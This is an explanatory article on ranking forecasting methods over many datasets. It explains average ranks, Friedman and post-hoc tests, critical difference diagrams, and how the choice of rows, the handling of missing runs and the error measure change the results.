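# Ranking forecasting methods over many datasets with critical difference diagrams and Conover's test

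## Why forecasting methods are compared by rank

A forecasting method predicts the future values of a time series, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity load, from its past values. Methods range from smoothing formulas of the 1950s to large neural networks, and none is best on every dataset. Researchers therefore run several methods on several datasets and look for an overall order. They often rank the methods on each dataset, average the ranks, and test whether chance alone could explain the differences. They usually show the results in a critical difference diagram, which marks each method's average rank on a line and uses bars to connect methods whose ranks do not differ significantly.

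A forecast is a value that a method predicts for a time still in the future when it makes the prediction. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the horizon as the length of the future period that the forecasts cover, counted from the last known observation. The test window is the stretch of real observations that researchers withhold from the method and then compare with its forecasts. An error measure is a formula that turns forecasts and outcomes into one number. The simplest is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between forecast and outcome.

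An error table lists the error of every method on every dataset under one error measure, with one row per dataset and one column per method. Statisticians call each row a block, and the methods in the columns form the pool. The MAE values in the table below come from *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2021), which presents a public collection of datasets with baseline results. SES and ETS are forms of exponential smoothing, which weights recent observations more heavily than old ones. Theta and ARIMA are other classical statistical methods, and PR is a regression fitted to all the series in a dataset at once.

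| Dataset (block) | SES | Theta | ETS | ARIMA | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN5 Daily | 6.63 | 3.80 | 3.72 | 4.41 | 5.47 |
| CIF 2016 | 581,876 | 714,819 | 642,421 | 469,059 | 563,206 |
| Tourism Monthly | 5,302 | 2,070 | 2,005 | 2,537 | 2,187 |
| M3 Monthly | 743 | 624 | 626 | 655 | 693 |
| Hospital | 21.76 | 18.54 | 17.97 | 19.60 | 19.24 |
| Carparts | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| *Mean of all six* | 97,992 | 119,589 | 107,512 | 78,713 | 94,352 |
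| *Mean without CIF 2016* | 1,215 | 543 | 531 | 643 | 581 |

### What goes wrong with an average of raw errors

Averaged over all six datasets, ARIMA is the best method and Theta the worst. The methods rank in the same order on CIF 2016 alone, which supplies between 99.0% and 99.6% of each method's total, so the other five datasets have almost no effect on the ranking. PR beats the next best method on Carparts by 23%, a large margin in forecasting, but that lead changes its mean of about 94,000 by only 0.02.

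Dropping CIF 2016 does not solve the problem, because the order of the means becomes ETS, Theta, PR, ARIMA, SES, the same as in the Tourism Monthly row, which has the next largest values. The choice of unit matters just as much. Merely recording CIF 2016 in millions would change the overall winner from ARIMA to ETS, even though the forecasts would be the same.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives two reasons for distrusting such averages. Errors from different domains may not be commensurable, meaning that an error of the same size can matter more in one domain than in another. One extreme result can also dominate an average, so a method's total failure on one dataset can hide fair results on most of the others, and one excellent result can hide generally mediocre ones. He allows an exception for closely related problems, such as medical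 databases on one disease from several hospitals. Similarly, a firm that forecasts demand for its own warehouses in one currency, and pays for the total error, has good reason to use the plain average.

Rescaling the errors removes the units, but one row can still dominate the comparison. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran thirteen forecasters on data published after the newest of the pretrained models came out. Their main error measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a method's error by the error that a naive forecast repeating the last season makes on the training data. One of the 47 series in their electricity group recorded hydroelectric generation in a Danish price area with essentially no hydro. Every reading in that series was zero except one of 10⁻⁶.

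The divisor for that series was about 10⁻⁹. Two neural models predicted a small positive amount where the true value was zero, and they scored 4 × 10⁸ and 6 × 10⁷. Averaged over 47 series, those scores alone bring the two models' group means to roughly 8.5 million and 1.3 million. After the researchers removed the series, the group means of all thirteen forecasters were between 1.05 and 1.44.

The conclusion from ranks was the same with and without the Danish series because one series can change a forecaster's average rank by only a limited amount. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the thirteen forecasters within each series, so one series can move a forecaster at most from rank 1 to rank 13. That changes its average rank over 47 series by 12/47, or about 0.26. One series can change a forecaster's average error without any such limit.

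### Ranking within a block

Within each block, a researcher gives rank 1 to the method with the smallest error in that row, rank 2 to the next, and so on. Only the order of the errors matters, so changing their unit, which multiplies the whole row by a positive constant, leaves the ranks unchanged. Methods with equal errors share the average of the places they occupy. ETS and ARIMA both have an error of 0.56 on Carparts, where they occupy places four and five, so each gets rank 4.5. That tie is probably partly due to rounding to two decimals, and a careful study ranks the unrounded errors. A method's average rank is the mean of its ranks over all blocks.

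| Block | SES | Theta | ETS | ARIMA | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN5 Daily | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| CIF 2016 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Tourism Monthly | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| M3 Monthly | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hospital | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Carparts | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| **Average rank** | 4.33 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.83 |

By average rank, Theta moves from last on the raw mean to a close second behind ETS, and ARIMA falls from first to fourth. Every dataset has the same weight, but removing one can still change the order. Without CIF 2016, Theta's average rank is 1.8 and ETS's is 1.9, so the top two swap places. A gap of 0.1 in average rank over five or six datasets means very little.

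Ranking also does not reduce the effect of outliers within a cell. The CIF 2016 errors are averages over many series, and a few series with huge values push those averages into six figures. The archive also lists the median MAE over the same series, which ranges from 70 to 107. ETS ranks first on CIF 2016 by this measure instead of fourth.

Errors on different scales can also be compared without ranks. In the benchmark *fev-bench* (2025), Shchur and colleagues divide each error by the error of a fixed baseline method, limit the ratio to the range from 0.01 to 100, and take the geometric mean over tasks. The limits reduce the influence of extreme values, as ranks did for the Danish series. Applied to the small error table with SES as the baseline, this method gives 0.74 for ETS, 0.76 for Theta and 0.77 for both PR and ARIMA, with PR slightly lower before rounding. The order is the same as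 by average rank, but the ratios also show the size of the differences. For example, ETS has about a quarter less error than SES.

Ranks discard the size of the differences between methods, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a method's rank also depends on which other methods are in the pool. However, ranks need no baseline or limits, can handle a degenerate row, and can be compared using tests that assume little about how errors are distributed.

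### Chance, and the number of pairs

Even equivalent methods would have slightly different average ranks, because chance determines which one does best on each dataset. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis that there is no effect, which here means that all methods in the pool are equivalent. If so, each of the five methods above should have an average rank near 3, the middle of the ranks from 1 to 5.

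The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as the observed ones if the null hypothesis is true. Demšar warns against mistaking it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Before looking at the results, researchers fix a significance level, usually 5%, and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it.

The Friedman test, which compares all the average ranks at once, gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the table above. This figure is rough because the usual approximation needs more than six datasets. Five equivalent methods would produce a spread at least this large about one time in seven, so these results do not establish either that the methods differ or that they are equal.

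Moghadasi and Ghaderi encountered the same situation in real results. A pretrained model had the best average rank in six of their seven groups, but on daily exchange rates the Friedman test did not reject the null hypothesis. They therefore count five wins instead of six, because the exchange-rate column has a winner "in the arithmetic sense only". This practice is stricter and better than marking the best number in each column in bold.

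Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that some methods differ. A second test, called a post-hoc test, compares the methods in pairs to find which ones differ. The number of pairs grows quickly. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k methods, which gives 10 for five methods, 21 for seven, and 78 for thirteen.

Demšar questions the practice in machine learning papers of comparing seven algorithms with 21 separate tests and listing the significant differences. If all seven are equivalent and each test uses the 5% level, on average about one of the 21 tests will give a false positive. The probability of at least one false positive is the family-wise error rate. It would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%, if the tests were independent. They are not, because each algorithm appears in six of them, and the rate is about 44% under the usual normal approximation for rank differences.

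The Nemenyi test keeps the family-wise error rate at the chosen level by requiring a larger gap between two average ranks for significance. The critical difference is the smallest gap that is significant in a post-hoc test. Conover's test instead bases its threshold on the variation in ranks that remains after removing the differences between methods.

### What the diagram looks like

A critical difference diagram is a horizontal axis marked with average ranks, from 1 to the number of methods. A thin line connects each method's name to its average rank on the axis. Thick horizontal bars connect groups of methods whose average ranks do not differ significantly in the post-hoc test, and a short segment above the axis usually shows the critical difference. Demšar put the best ranks on the right, but many later diagrams put them on the left, so it helps to check the direction of the axis first.

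His example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. The plain version has an average rank of 3.14. Tuning the parameter cf gives 2.89, tuning the parameter m gives 2.00, and tuning both gives 1.96. At a significance level of 10%, the critical difference is 1.12. One bar joins the plain version to the cf version, and a second bar joins the cf version to the other two. The plain version is therefore significantly worse than both versions with a tuned m, but the cf version does not differ significantly from any of the others.

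The data are not sufficient to tell which group the cf version belongs to. Demšar calls it nonsense to say that it belongs to both, since one algorithm cannot come from two different populations. A diagram of the five forecasting methods above would have a single bar across all of them.

### Where the method comes from

The Friedman test is almost seventy years older than the critical difference diagram. In *The use of ranks to avoid the assumption of normality*, Friedman (1937) proposed ranks as an alternative to the analysis of variance, the standard test for differences between several means, which assumes normally distributed data. He later compared the two tests on 56 independent problems and, according to Demšar, they mostly agreed. In two cases only the analysis of variance found a significant difference, and in four only the rank test did.

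For a long time, forecasters ranked methods without testing the rankings. Organisers of the M competitions, public contests between forecasting methods, reported rankings in the first contest and again in M3, which covered 3,003 series (University of Nicosia, *M3 competition*) and whose results appeared in 2000. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, applied the first formal tests to those results, comparing each method with the best one and with the mean of all. They confirmed that some methods were significantly better than others and that complexity did not make methods more accurate. They considered it unproven that a combination of methods beats its components, a popular conclusion from M3. The combination had beaten two of its three components only a little more than half the time (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026, *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination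 under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*).

Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, objected to the null hypothesis used by Koning and colleagues, who had tested the combination against all of its components, including the best. He argued that a forecaster rarely knows beforehand which component will be best, so the useful comparison is with the typical component. The M3 combination had 4.7% less error than the typical component, and thirty earlier studies that he had collected showed an average reduction of 12.5%. The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Armstrong also recommended that journals discourage significance tests altogether in favour of reporting the size of the differences, a much stronger claim that the M3 dispute by itself does not support.

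Demšar read five years of proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning and found no established procedure for comparing algorithms over several datasets. His 2006 paper recommended the Friedman test with a post-hoc test for comparing classifiers, which are programs that assign examples to categories, and introduced the critical difference diagram to present the results. The procedure needs only a table of scores, so it also works for forecasting methods, and forecasters have adopted it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi cite both Demšar and Koning and colleagues for their comparisons by average rank. The forecasting benchmark *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) includes average rank as a scale-free metric. In *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026), Painsky attributes the wide use of average ranks to their simplicity, but he prefers to estimate how likely each method is to win on the next dataset.

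## Choosing the rows of the error table

The number of rows in the error table affects whether a gap between two average ranks is significant, and the same forecasts can fill tables of very different lengths. *Profit-oriented sales forecasting* (2020) compares 26 models on 35 sales series, with 24 one-month-ahead forecasts per model and series. Each model makes 840 forecasts, but the study's Friedman test has 35 rows, one per series. The critical difference of the Nemenyi test is proportional to 1/√N for N rows, so using one row per forecast would have made it almost five times smaller, even though the data would still cover only 35 series.

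For classifiers, Demšar defines the sample size as the number of datasets, regardless of how many test examples each contains or how often a researcher resamples them. He expects the sample to be as small as five and usually well below 30. More test examples make the error in one cell more reliable, but they don't show how the methods would compare on a different dataset, which is what the statistical test is meant to establish.

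The rows must also be independent. Two rows are independent if the ranking of the methods on one does not help predict how their ranking on the other differs by chance from their typical ranking. Rows that share a dataset, a period or a trained model are rarely independent.

### Five candidates for a row

| One row per | What a significant result supports | Why rows may be dependent |
|---|---|---|
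| Dataset | A difference on new datasets like those tested | Two datasets can come from one source |
| Series | A difference on new series from the same datasets | Series in a dataset share events, and often one trained model |
| Horizon | A difference on the same data at similar horizons | A long forecast usually includes the steps of a shorter one |
| Test window | A difference in other periods of the same series | Neighbouring windows overlap or share conditions |
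| Random seed | A difference after retraining on the same data | Every run uses the same data |

Datasets are the safest choice of rows, but datasets with different names can share a source. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, trace the data behind public rankings of forecasting models. They find that the 27 evaluation units of Chronos Benchmark II come from 19 sources and the 97 configurations of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard come from 28 datasets. They write that configurations of one dataset "rise and fall together".

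Using one row per series gives many more rows than using one per dataset. *SETAR-Tree* (2022), which introduces a forecaster built from decision trees, ranks the methods on individual series from eight datasets. It argues that each method, once trained, forecasts every series in isolation, so a test on series uses much more information than a test on eight dataset averages. Large datasets would otherwise dominate such a table, so the researchers used only the first 1,000 series of two datasets and one of the ten departments in a third, the Walmart sales data of the M5 competition.

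That step balances the datasets but does not make the series independent. Several of the methods train one global model on all the series in a dataset, so a poor fit raises the error in all of that dataset's rows. The choice of datasets matters even more, because the researchers mostly chose data on which global tree models were already known to forecast well and left out the M3 and M4 competition data as too heterogeneous. Even with thousands of series, the table can show that the new method wins on data of this kind, but not how it would perform on datasets chosen without regard to trees.

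The BOOM benchmark, which consists of monitoring data from computer systems, shows how much the choice of rows can matter. Sikder and Pillutla tested the nine pairs of methods ranked next to each other in its top ten. All nine pairs differed significantly when each of the 2,554 series was treated as an independent source. With the same forecasts but the series grouped into 23 domains, five did.

Horizons are a weaker choice of row. *Probabilistic AutoRegressive Neural Networks for Accurate Long-range Forecasting* (2022) ranks 14 forecasters across the test horizons of 12 datasets, so each dataset enters the table several times. *EpiCastBench* (2026), a benchmark of epidemic forecasts, runs a separate Friedman test for each horizon. Every test gives a p-value below 0.01, but the pretrained model TimesFM has the best average rank by MASE at long horizons, and another pretrained model, Chronos-2,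 has the best at medium and short ones. Pooling the horizons in one table would have hidden that change and counted the same epidemics several times.

Test windows often overlap. If a researcher makes a 96-step forecast at every time step, consecutive windows share 95 of their 96 outcomes. Even windows that do not overlap can fall in the same unusual week.

Rerunning a method with a different random seed changes the chance elements of training but adds no new data. Demšar notes that versions of the Friedman test can use several observations per cell, but only if the observations are independent, and repeated samples from one dataset overlap. Researchers should therefore average the errors over seeds before ranking.

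### Seven datasets and 28 rows

Kim and colleagues published the same comparison with two choices of row. They add a correction layer to forecasting models that can't be retrained and compare four options: the unchanged base model, a static corrector fitted once, and two "gates" that combine two or three forecasts with weights based on recent errors. They applied each option to four base models on seven datasets, which gives 28 rows. They ran every combination five times and sensibly averaged the runs. Treating each run as a separate row would have given 140 rows and cut the critical difference from 0.886 to 0.40.

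With 28 rows, the Nemenyi test separates the base model from each of the three corrections but does not separate the corrections from one another. The researchers point out that the rows are not independent, because four base models share each dataset. For a stricter test, they averaged each method's change in error over the base models, ranked the methods once per dataset, and ran the test again. This left seven rows instead of 28, which doubled the critical difference.

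| Rows | Methods | Critical difference | Friedman p | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 dataset–model pairs | 4 | 0.886 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | Base model and each of the three corrections |
| 7 datasets | 4 | 1.77 | 0.008 | Base model and three-forecast gate |
| 14 pairs with trained base models | 5 | 1.630 | 0.001 | Base model and static corrector; base model and three-forecast gate |
| 7 datasets, trained base models | 5 | 2.31 | 0.038 | Base model and three-forecast gate |
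| 7 datasets, one base model | 7 | 3.405 | 0.25 | None |

The three-forecast gate still beats the unchanged model, so the main finding holds. The static corrector lowered the error on all 28 pairs, but the evidence for it no longer holds.

The last line of the table adds two published adaptation methods that ran with only one of the base models. The average ranks of the seven methods run from 3.143 to 6.000. This range of 2.857 is smaller than the critical difference of 3.405, so no two methods differ significantly. Seven datasets are too few to show how these seven methods compare.

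Dependent rows can inflate the Friedman test's false positive rate. Suppose the methods ranked in the same order for all four base models on every dataset. The 28 rows would then be seven rows repeated four times. The average ranks would stay the same, but the Friedman statistic would be four times too large. If the four methods were equivalent, a test at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference about 58% of the time.

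Rows that share a dataset are usually only partly dependent. If each dataset contributes m rows, and the rank differences between two methods have correlation ρ within a dataset, the table's N rows are equivalent to N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent rows. With four rows per dataset and a correlation of 0.5, the 28 rows would be equivalent to about 11, and the critical difference for four methods would be 1.40.

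Even seven may be too high a count, because four of the datasets are hourly and 15-minute recordings of the same two electricity transformers. That leaves five separate sources. With five rows, the critical difference for four methods is 2.10, and the largest possible gap in average rank is 3.

Researchers can also keep all the rows and account for the dependence in the test. Sikder and Pillutla take the difference between two methods in every row, then flip the signs of all rows from the same source together. Repeating this for every pattern of signs shows how large the average difference would be by chance. Seven sources allow only 128 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. That is low enough for one planned comparison, but not for all six pairs among four methods if each pair must pass at 0.05/6, or 0.008.

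### From six datasets to 380 windows

Changing what counts as a row can also make a weak result look overwhelming. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (Manokhin, 2026) proposes a forecaster that draws possible future values from past values at the same point in the season and from the past errors of a seasonal naive forecast. The paper compares it with DeepNPTS, a neural network, on the six datasets that DeepNPTS's developers had used.

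The main error measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores a whole predicted distribution. The new method wins on five of the six datasets by CRPS and on three by mean quantile loss. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win on at least five of six datasets about 22% of the time, so neither count is significant.

Manokhin argues that six datasets cannot support strong claims and that the forecast window is the right unit of analysis. Each dataset has ten series with five to seven windows each, for a total of 380 windows. He applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a rank test for two methods, to these windows and got p-values of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for CRPS and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the quantile loss. Each method won three of the six datasets on the quantile loss.

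Six datasets do give little power, but using windows as rows answers a different question. For the four hourly datasets, each window covers 24 hours and the next one starts where it ends. The 70 rows from the traffic dataset are therefore ten series over seven consecutive days, and a holiday in that week could affect all ten. The tiny p-values support the claim that the new method does better on these 60 series around these dates, though they overstate the evidence for it because the windows are dependent. They provide almost no evidence about how the method would do on a seventh dataset.

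They also do not extend to other ways of running DeepNPTS. Manokhin retrained it from scratch on every series, which was so slow that he used only ten series per dataset. He did not tune it for each dataset, and he limits his conclusion to that configuration. However, DeepNPTS's 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely on all six datasets, and only 66% of the time on average.

### Very large numbers of series

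The M4 competition had 100,000 series. With ten methods and one row per series, the critical difference is about 0.043 ranks. If nine of the methods are equally good and the tenth beats each of them on 50.5% of the series, its average rank is 0.05 better than theirs. It would therefore be significantly better than all nine under the Nemenyi test, although few forecasters would change their software for that advantage.

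Such a result is not an error if the series are independent. Demšar imagines an algorithm that beats another on each of a thousand datasets, always by a margin too small to be significant on its own. Chance could explain any one of those wins, but hardly all of them. A large table can therefore show that a difference exists, but the size of that difference has to be measured separately.

*QuitoBench* (2026) ranks ten models on 1,290 matched items and reports a Friedman statistic of 7,122, with a p-value of practically zero. The maximum for a table of that size is 1,290 × 9 = 11,610, so the statistic is 61% of the maximum and the models come in a fairly consistent order. The p-value could not have shown this, because the 5% threshold for ten models is 16.9, or 0.15% of the maximum, so an almost random order would also have been significant.

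Very large datasets also distort a table that combines several collections. One comparison of 47 forecasting models on eight datasets left the M4 monthly data out of its significance test to keep them from dominating the result. M4 monthly has 48,000 series and the other seven datasets have 5,396 in total, so with one row per series, M4 monthly would have supplied 90% of the rows.

Leaving out M4 monthly solves that problem but discards the largest source of evidence. With one row per dataset, M4 monthly would be one of eight rows. Researchers who want to use the individual series can rank the methods on each series, average those ranks within each dataset, and use the datasets as rows.

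### Failed and missing runs

The Friedman test needs a result in every cell, but methods crash, run out of memory or need longer histories than a series provides. Researchers usually drop the row, give the failed method the last rank, or substitute the error of a simple baseline. To see the effect of this choice, suppose that ARIMA had failed on CIF 2016, where it had the lowest error in the table of six datasets and five methods from the Monash archive.

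| Treatment of the missing result | SES | Theta | ETS | ARIMA | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 4.33 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.83 |
| Drop the CIF 2016 row | 4.60 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 3.70 | 3.00 |
| Give ARIMA the last rank | 4.17 | 2.17 | 2.08 | 3.92 | 2.67 |
| Substitute the error of SES | 4.25 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 2.67 |

Dropping the row moves Theta ahead of ETS, although neither failed. Giving ARIMA the last rank penalizes it most and improves the average rank of every other method. Substituting the SES error ties ARIMA with SES on that dataset, a mild penalty here because SES came third of five. Substituting a very weak baseline's error would penalize ARIMA almost as much as the last rank.

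Dropping rows is the riskiest of these, because failures are rarely random. Kim and colleagues could not run their proposed gate in its standard form on an eighth dataset, a weekly influenza series, because it has 966 records and the standard layout needs at least 1,358. They left the dataset out of the main tables and reported it separately. In 50 trials with shortened layouts, a plain corrector fitted on held-out data beat the gate every time. The missing row therefore came from a dataset that suits the gate badly, and few studies would have published those trials.

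Another option is to remove the column. *Profit-oriented sales forecasting* includes only models that completed both parameter tuning and feature selection. This keeps all 35 rows, but it changes which methods are compared and hides the failures from anyone choosing a method. Kim and colleagues used separate tables for different sets of methods, which kept every table complete but left the widest comparison with only seven rows.

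*MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of artificially generated time series, sets its rule for failed runs in advance. One of its measures is how well a model performs after training on the generated series. If the model cannot be trained on them, the cell receives the chance-level score or the worst score of any method in the same setting, whichever is worse. The rule applies to single runs within a dataset, so a method that fails once gets a worse score but does not automatically come last on the whole dataset.

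When a forecasting method fails on a dataset, giving it the last rank is a sensible default, but using a baseline's result is better where a real user would fall back on that baseline. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results and publish the number of failures for each method.

The Skillings–Mack test extends the Friedman test to tables with missing results. In a row where only kᵢ methods have results, it ranks those methods from 1 to kᵢ, subtracts the middle rank (kᵢ + 1)/2, and multiplies the difference by √(12/(kᵢ + 1)) so that rows of different lengths are comparable. A missing method counts as average in that row. In one *MarathonTS* comparison of 13 methods, this test gave a p-value of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ on all nine datasets, while a test on the five complete datasets gave 0.0065. The lower p-value is valid only if the gaps are unrelated to how well the missing methods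 would have done. This fails when a method crashes on the hardest datasets, because the test scores it as average there when it should score badly.

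## How the choice of error measure changes the ranking

Each cell of the error table reduces a set of forecasts to one number. Two error measures can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders because they may have different ideal forecasts or weight the series in a dataset differently, and because researchers may average the errors differently. A critical difference diagram therefore applies only to the error measure used to make it.

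### The formulas

In the formulas below, yₜ is the outcome at time t, ŷₜ is the forecast for that time, and n is the number of forecasts behind the cell. Four common measures need nothing else:

- MAE, the mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ|
- RMSE, the root mean squared error = √[(1/n) Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)²]
- MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error = (100/n) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / |yₜ|
- sMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error = (200/n) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / (|yₜ| + |ŷₜ|)

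Two others divide the error by the typical error of a naive forecast on the training data. T is the number of training observations, m is the number of steps in a season (12 for monthly data), and the sums in a and b run over the training data:

- MASE, the mean absolute scaled error = MAE / a, where a = Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| / (T − m)
- RMSSE, the root mean squared scaled error = RMSE / √b, where b = Σ (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² / (T − 1)

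Many methods also forecast quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value the outcome should stay below with 90% probability. For a quantile forecast ŷ at level q, the quantile loss is 2q(y − ŷ) if the outcome y is above the forecast and 2(1 − q)(ŷ − y) if it is below. At level 0.9, an outcome 10 units above the forecast gives a loss of 18, and an outcome 10 units below it gives a loss of 2. At level 0.5, the quantile loss is the absolute error.

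- Weighted quantile loss (WQL) = the sum of the quantile losses over all forecasts, averaged over the chosen levels and divided by Σ |yₜ|
- CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score = the average quantile loss over all levels from 0 to 1

Researchers usually approximate the CRPS with the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, which leaves out the tails of the distribution. If a method gives the same value for every quantile, its CRPS equals its absolute error.

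### Each measure has its own ideal forecast

Suppose the outcomes are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and two methods each forecast a constant. The first always forecasts 2, the median of the outcomes, and has an MAE of 2.0 and an RMSE of 4.47. The second always forecasts 4, the mean, and has an MAE of 3.2 and an RMSE of 4.0. The first method therefore ranks higher by MAE, and the second ranks higher by RMSE.

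The constant forecast with the lowest MAE is the median of the outcomes, because raising a forecast slightly increases the absolute error for every outcome below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every outcome above it. The change in squared error also depends on how far away each outcome is, so the RMSE is lowest at the mean. Dividing by a scale does not change this, so the best forecast is the same for MASE as for MAE, and for RMSSE as for RMSE. The mean and median are equal for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones, and sales and the electricity use of single homes are usually skewed.

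Percentage errors move the ideal forecast again. The table below shows three constant forecasts for the outcomes 2, 2, 12, 12 and 12.

| Constant forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.75 | 50% | 86% |
| 8 (the mean) | 4.8 | 4.90 | 140% | 72% |
| 12 (the median) | 4.0 | 6.32 | 200% | 57% |

MAE, RMSE and MAPE each rank a different method first. MAPE divides each error by the outcome, so an error of a given size counts six times as much when the outcome is 2 as when it is 12. A nonnegative forecast that is too low can have a percentage error of at most 100%, but a forecast that is too high has no such limit. Even a constant forecast of zero would score 100% here and beat both the mean and the median.

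sMAPE has a bias in the other direction. If the outcome is 10, forecasts of 5 and 15 both have a percentage error of 50%, but their sMAPE values are 67% and 40%. As Hewamalage and colleagues point out, sMAPE may therefore favour a method that forecasts slightly too high. Zeros cause further trouble. MAPE is undefined when an outcome is zero, and sMAPE is 200% for every non-zero forecast of a zero, however close.

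Percentage errors also need a meaningful zero. Suppose the temperature is 1 °C on one day and 20 °C on another. Method A misses by 1 and 6 degrees, and method B by 2 and 1. In Celsius, A has the lower MAPE, at 65% against 102.5%. In Fahrenheit, B has the lower MAPE for the same forecasts, at 6.6% against 10.6%. Changing units usually leaves ranks unchanged, but converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also shifts the zero.

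Real forecasts show the same effects. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) compares 24 configurations of forecasting models on the daily electricity use of 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Each configuration made 54,720 forecasts, up to 30 days ahead from 48 weekly starting points. Daily use is skewed, with many ordinary days and a few very high ones. In an early run, Neupane trained models based on decision trees to minimise squared error, and 57% of outcomes fell below the models' intended median forecasts. With absolute error instead, the share was 51%.

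The order of two simple baselines in that study depends on the measure. One repeats the last day and the other repeats the same weekday of the last week. For forecasts up to seven days ahead, the last-day forecast has a marginally lower MAE, at 7.04 kWh against 7.05. By R², which orders methods by their total squared error, the weekly forecast is better, at 0.414 against 0.385. The last-day forecast is far worse by CRPS, with an average rank of 24.00, so it came last of 24 in every house. Its 80% intervals are 42.6 kWh wide and contain 96% of the outcomes, while those of the weekly forecast are 25.7 kWh wide and contain 86%.

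XGBoost, a tree-based model, has an MAE of 5.65 kWh, lower than that of every neural network trained on the same data. But it ranks only 15th by average scaled CRPS, because its 80% intervals are too narrow and contain 74% of the outcomes. A diagram based on only one of these measures would hide either the narrow intervals or the accurate point forecasts.

### When scaling changes the ranks

If each row of the error table is one series, MAE and MASE give identical ranks. MASE divides MAE by a scale a that depends only on the training data, so the scale is the same for every method in the row. RMSE and RMSSE give identical ranks for the same reason. Changing the season length m multiplies every MASE value in the row by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranks either. MAPE can rank the methods differently because it divides each error by a different outcome.

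MAE and MASE can rank methods differently on a dataset only when researchers average errors over several series before ranking. For example, if a dataset has two series with naive training errors of 100 and 1, MASE divides the first series' MAE by 100 and the second's by 1 before averaging.

| | Series 1 | Series 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (naive error) | 100 | 1 | |
| MAE of method A | 90 | 1.5 | **45.75** |
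| MAE of method B | 100 | 0.5 | 50.25 |
| MASE of method A | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| MASE of method B | 1.00 | 0.50 | **0.75** |

Method A wins by mean MAE because its error is 10 units lower on the large series, while Method B wins by mean MASE because its error on the small series is half that of the naive forecast. As with raw averages over datasets, MAE suits a firm whose costs depend on the total error, and MASE suits a researcher who wants every series to count about equally. If each series were a row in the ranking table, each method would win once under either measure, and they would tie with an average rank of 1.5.

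A scale can also give one series far too much weight, as the nearly constant Danish electricity series did. Less extreme cases are easier to miss. *fev-bench* points out that updates to a common data-handling library can change the frequency that software infers for a series, which changes m and therefore the MASE. This cannot change how methods rank on a single series, but it changes how much each series counts when researchers average over a dataset.

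Among probabilistic measures, weighted quantile loss (WQL) adds up losses in the original units, so series with large values dominate it. Scaled quantile loss, the main probabilistic measure in *fev-bench*, divides each series' loss by the scaling factor used in MASE. Two benchmarks that both report "quantile loss" can therefore rank the same models differently, even if neither contains an error.

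MASE does not directly show whether a method beats the naive forecast over the test period. In Neupane's study, the weekly naive forecast has a MASE of 0.861 rather than 1 because electricity use was more volatile in the training years than in the test year. At long horizons, MASE is often far above 1 because its scale comes from forecasts only one step or one season ahead.

### Averaging over series and horizons

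Even with one error measure, a dataset with many series needs a rule for combining the errors across series, and that rule can change the ranking. Suppose method A has a MASE of 0.8 on four series and 3.0 on the fifth, while method B has 1.0 on all five. B has the lower mean MASE (1.0 against 1.24), but A has the lower median (0.8 against 1.0).

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean | Average rank over the series |
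|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.24 | **0.80** | 1.04 | **1.2** |
| Method B | **1.00** | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.8 |

A ranks first by median error and by average rank because it is better on most series. Neither measure reflects the size of its failure on the fifth series, but the arithmetic mean does. In the earlier CIF 2016 example, using the median instead of the mean moved ETS from fourth to first. The right choice depends on whether a rare large failure matters to the person who will use the forecasts.

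A single error close to zero can also distort the geometric mean. A method with an error of 0.001 on one series and 2 on the other four has a geometric mean of 0.44, which is better than B's 1.0 even though the method's error is twice B's on four of the five series. Relative errors in particular need a check for values close to zero before they are averaged this way.

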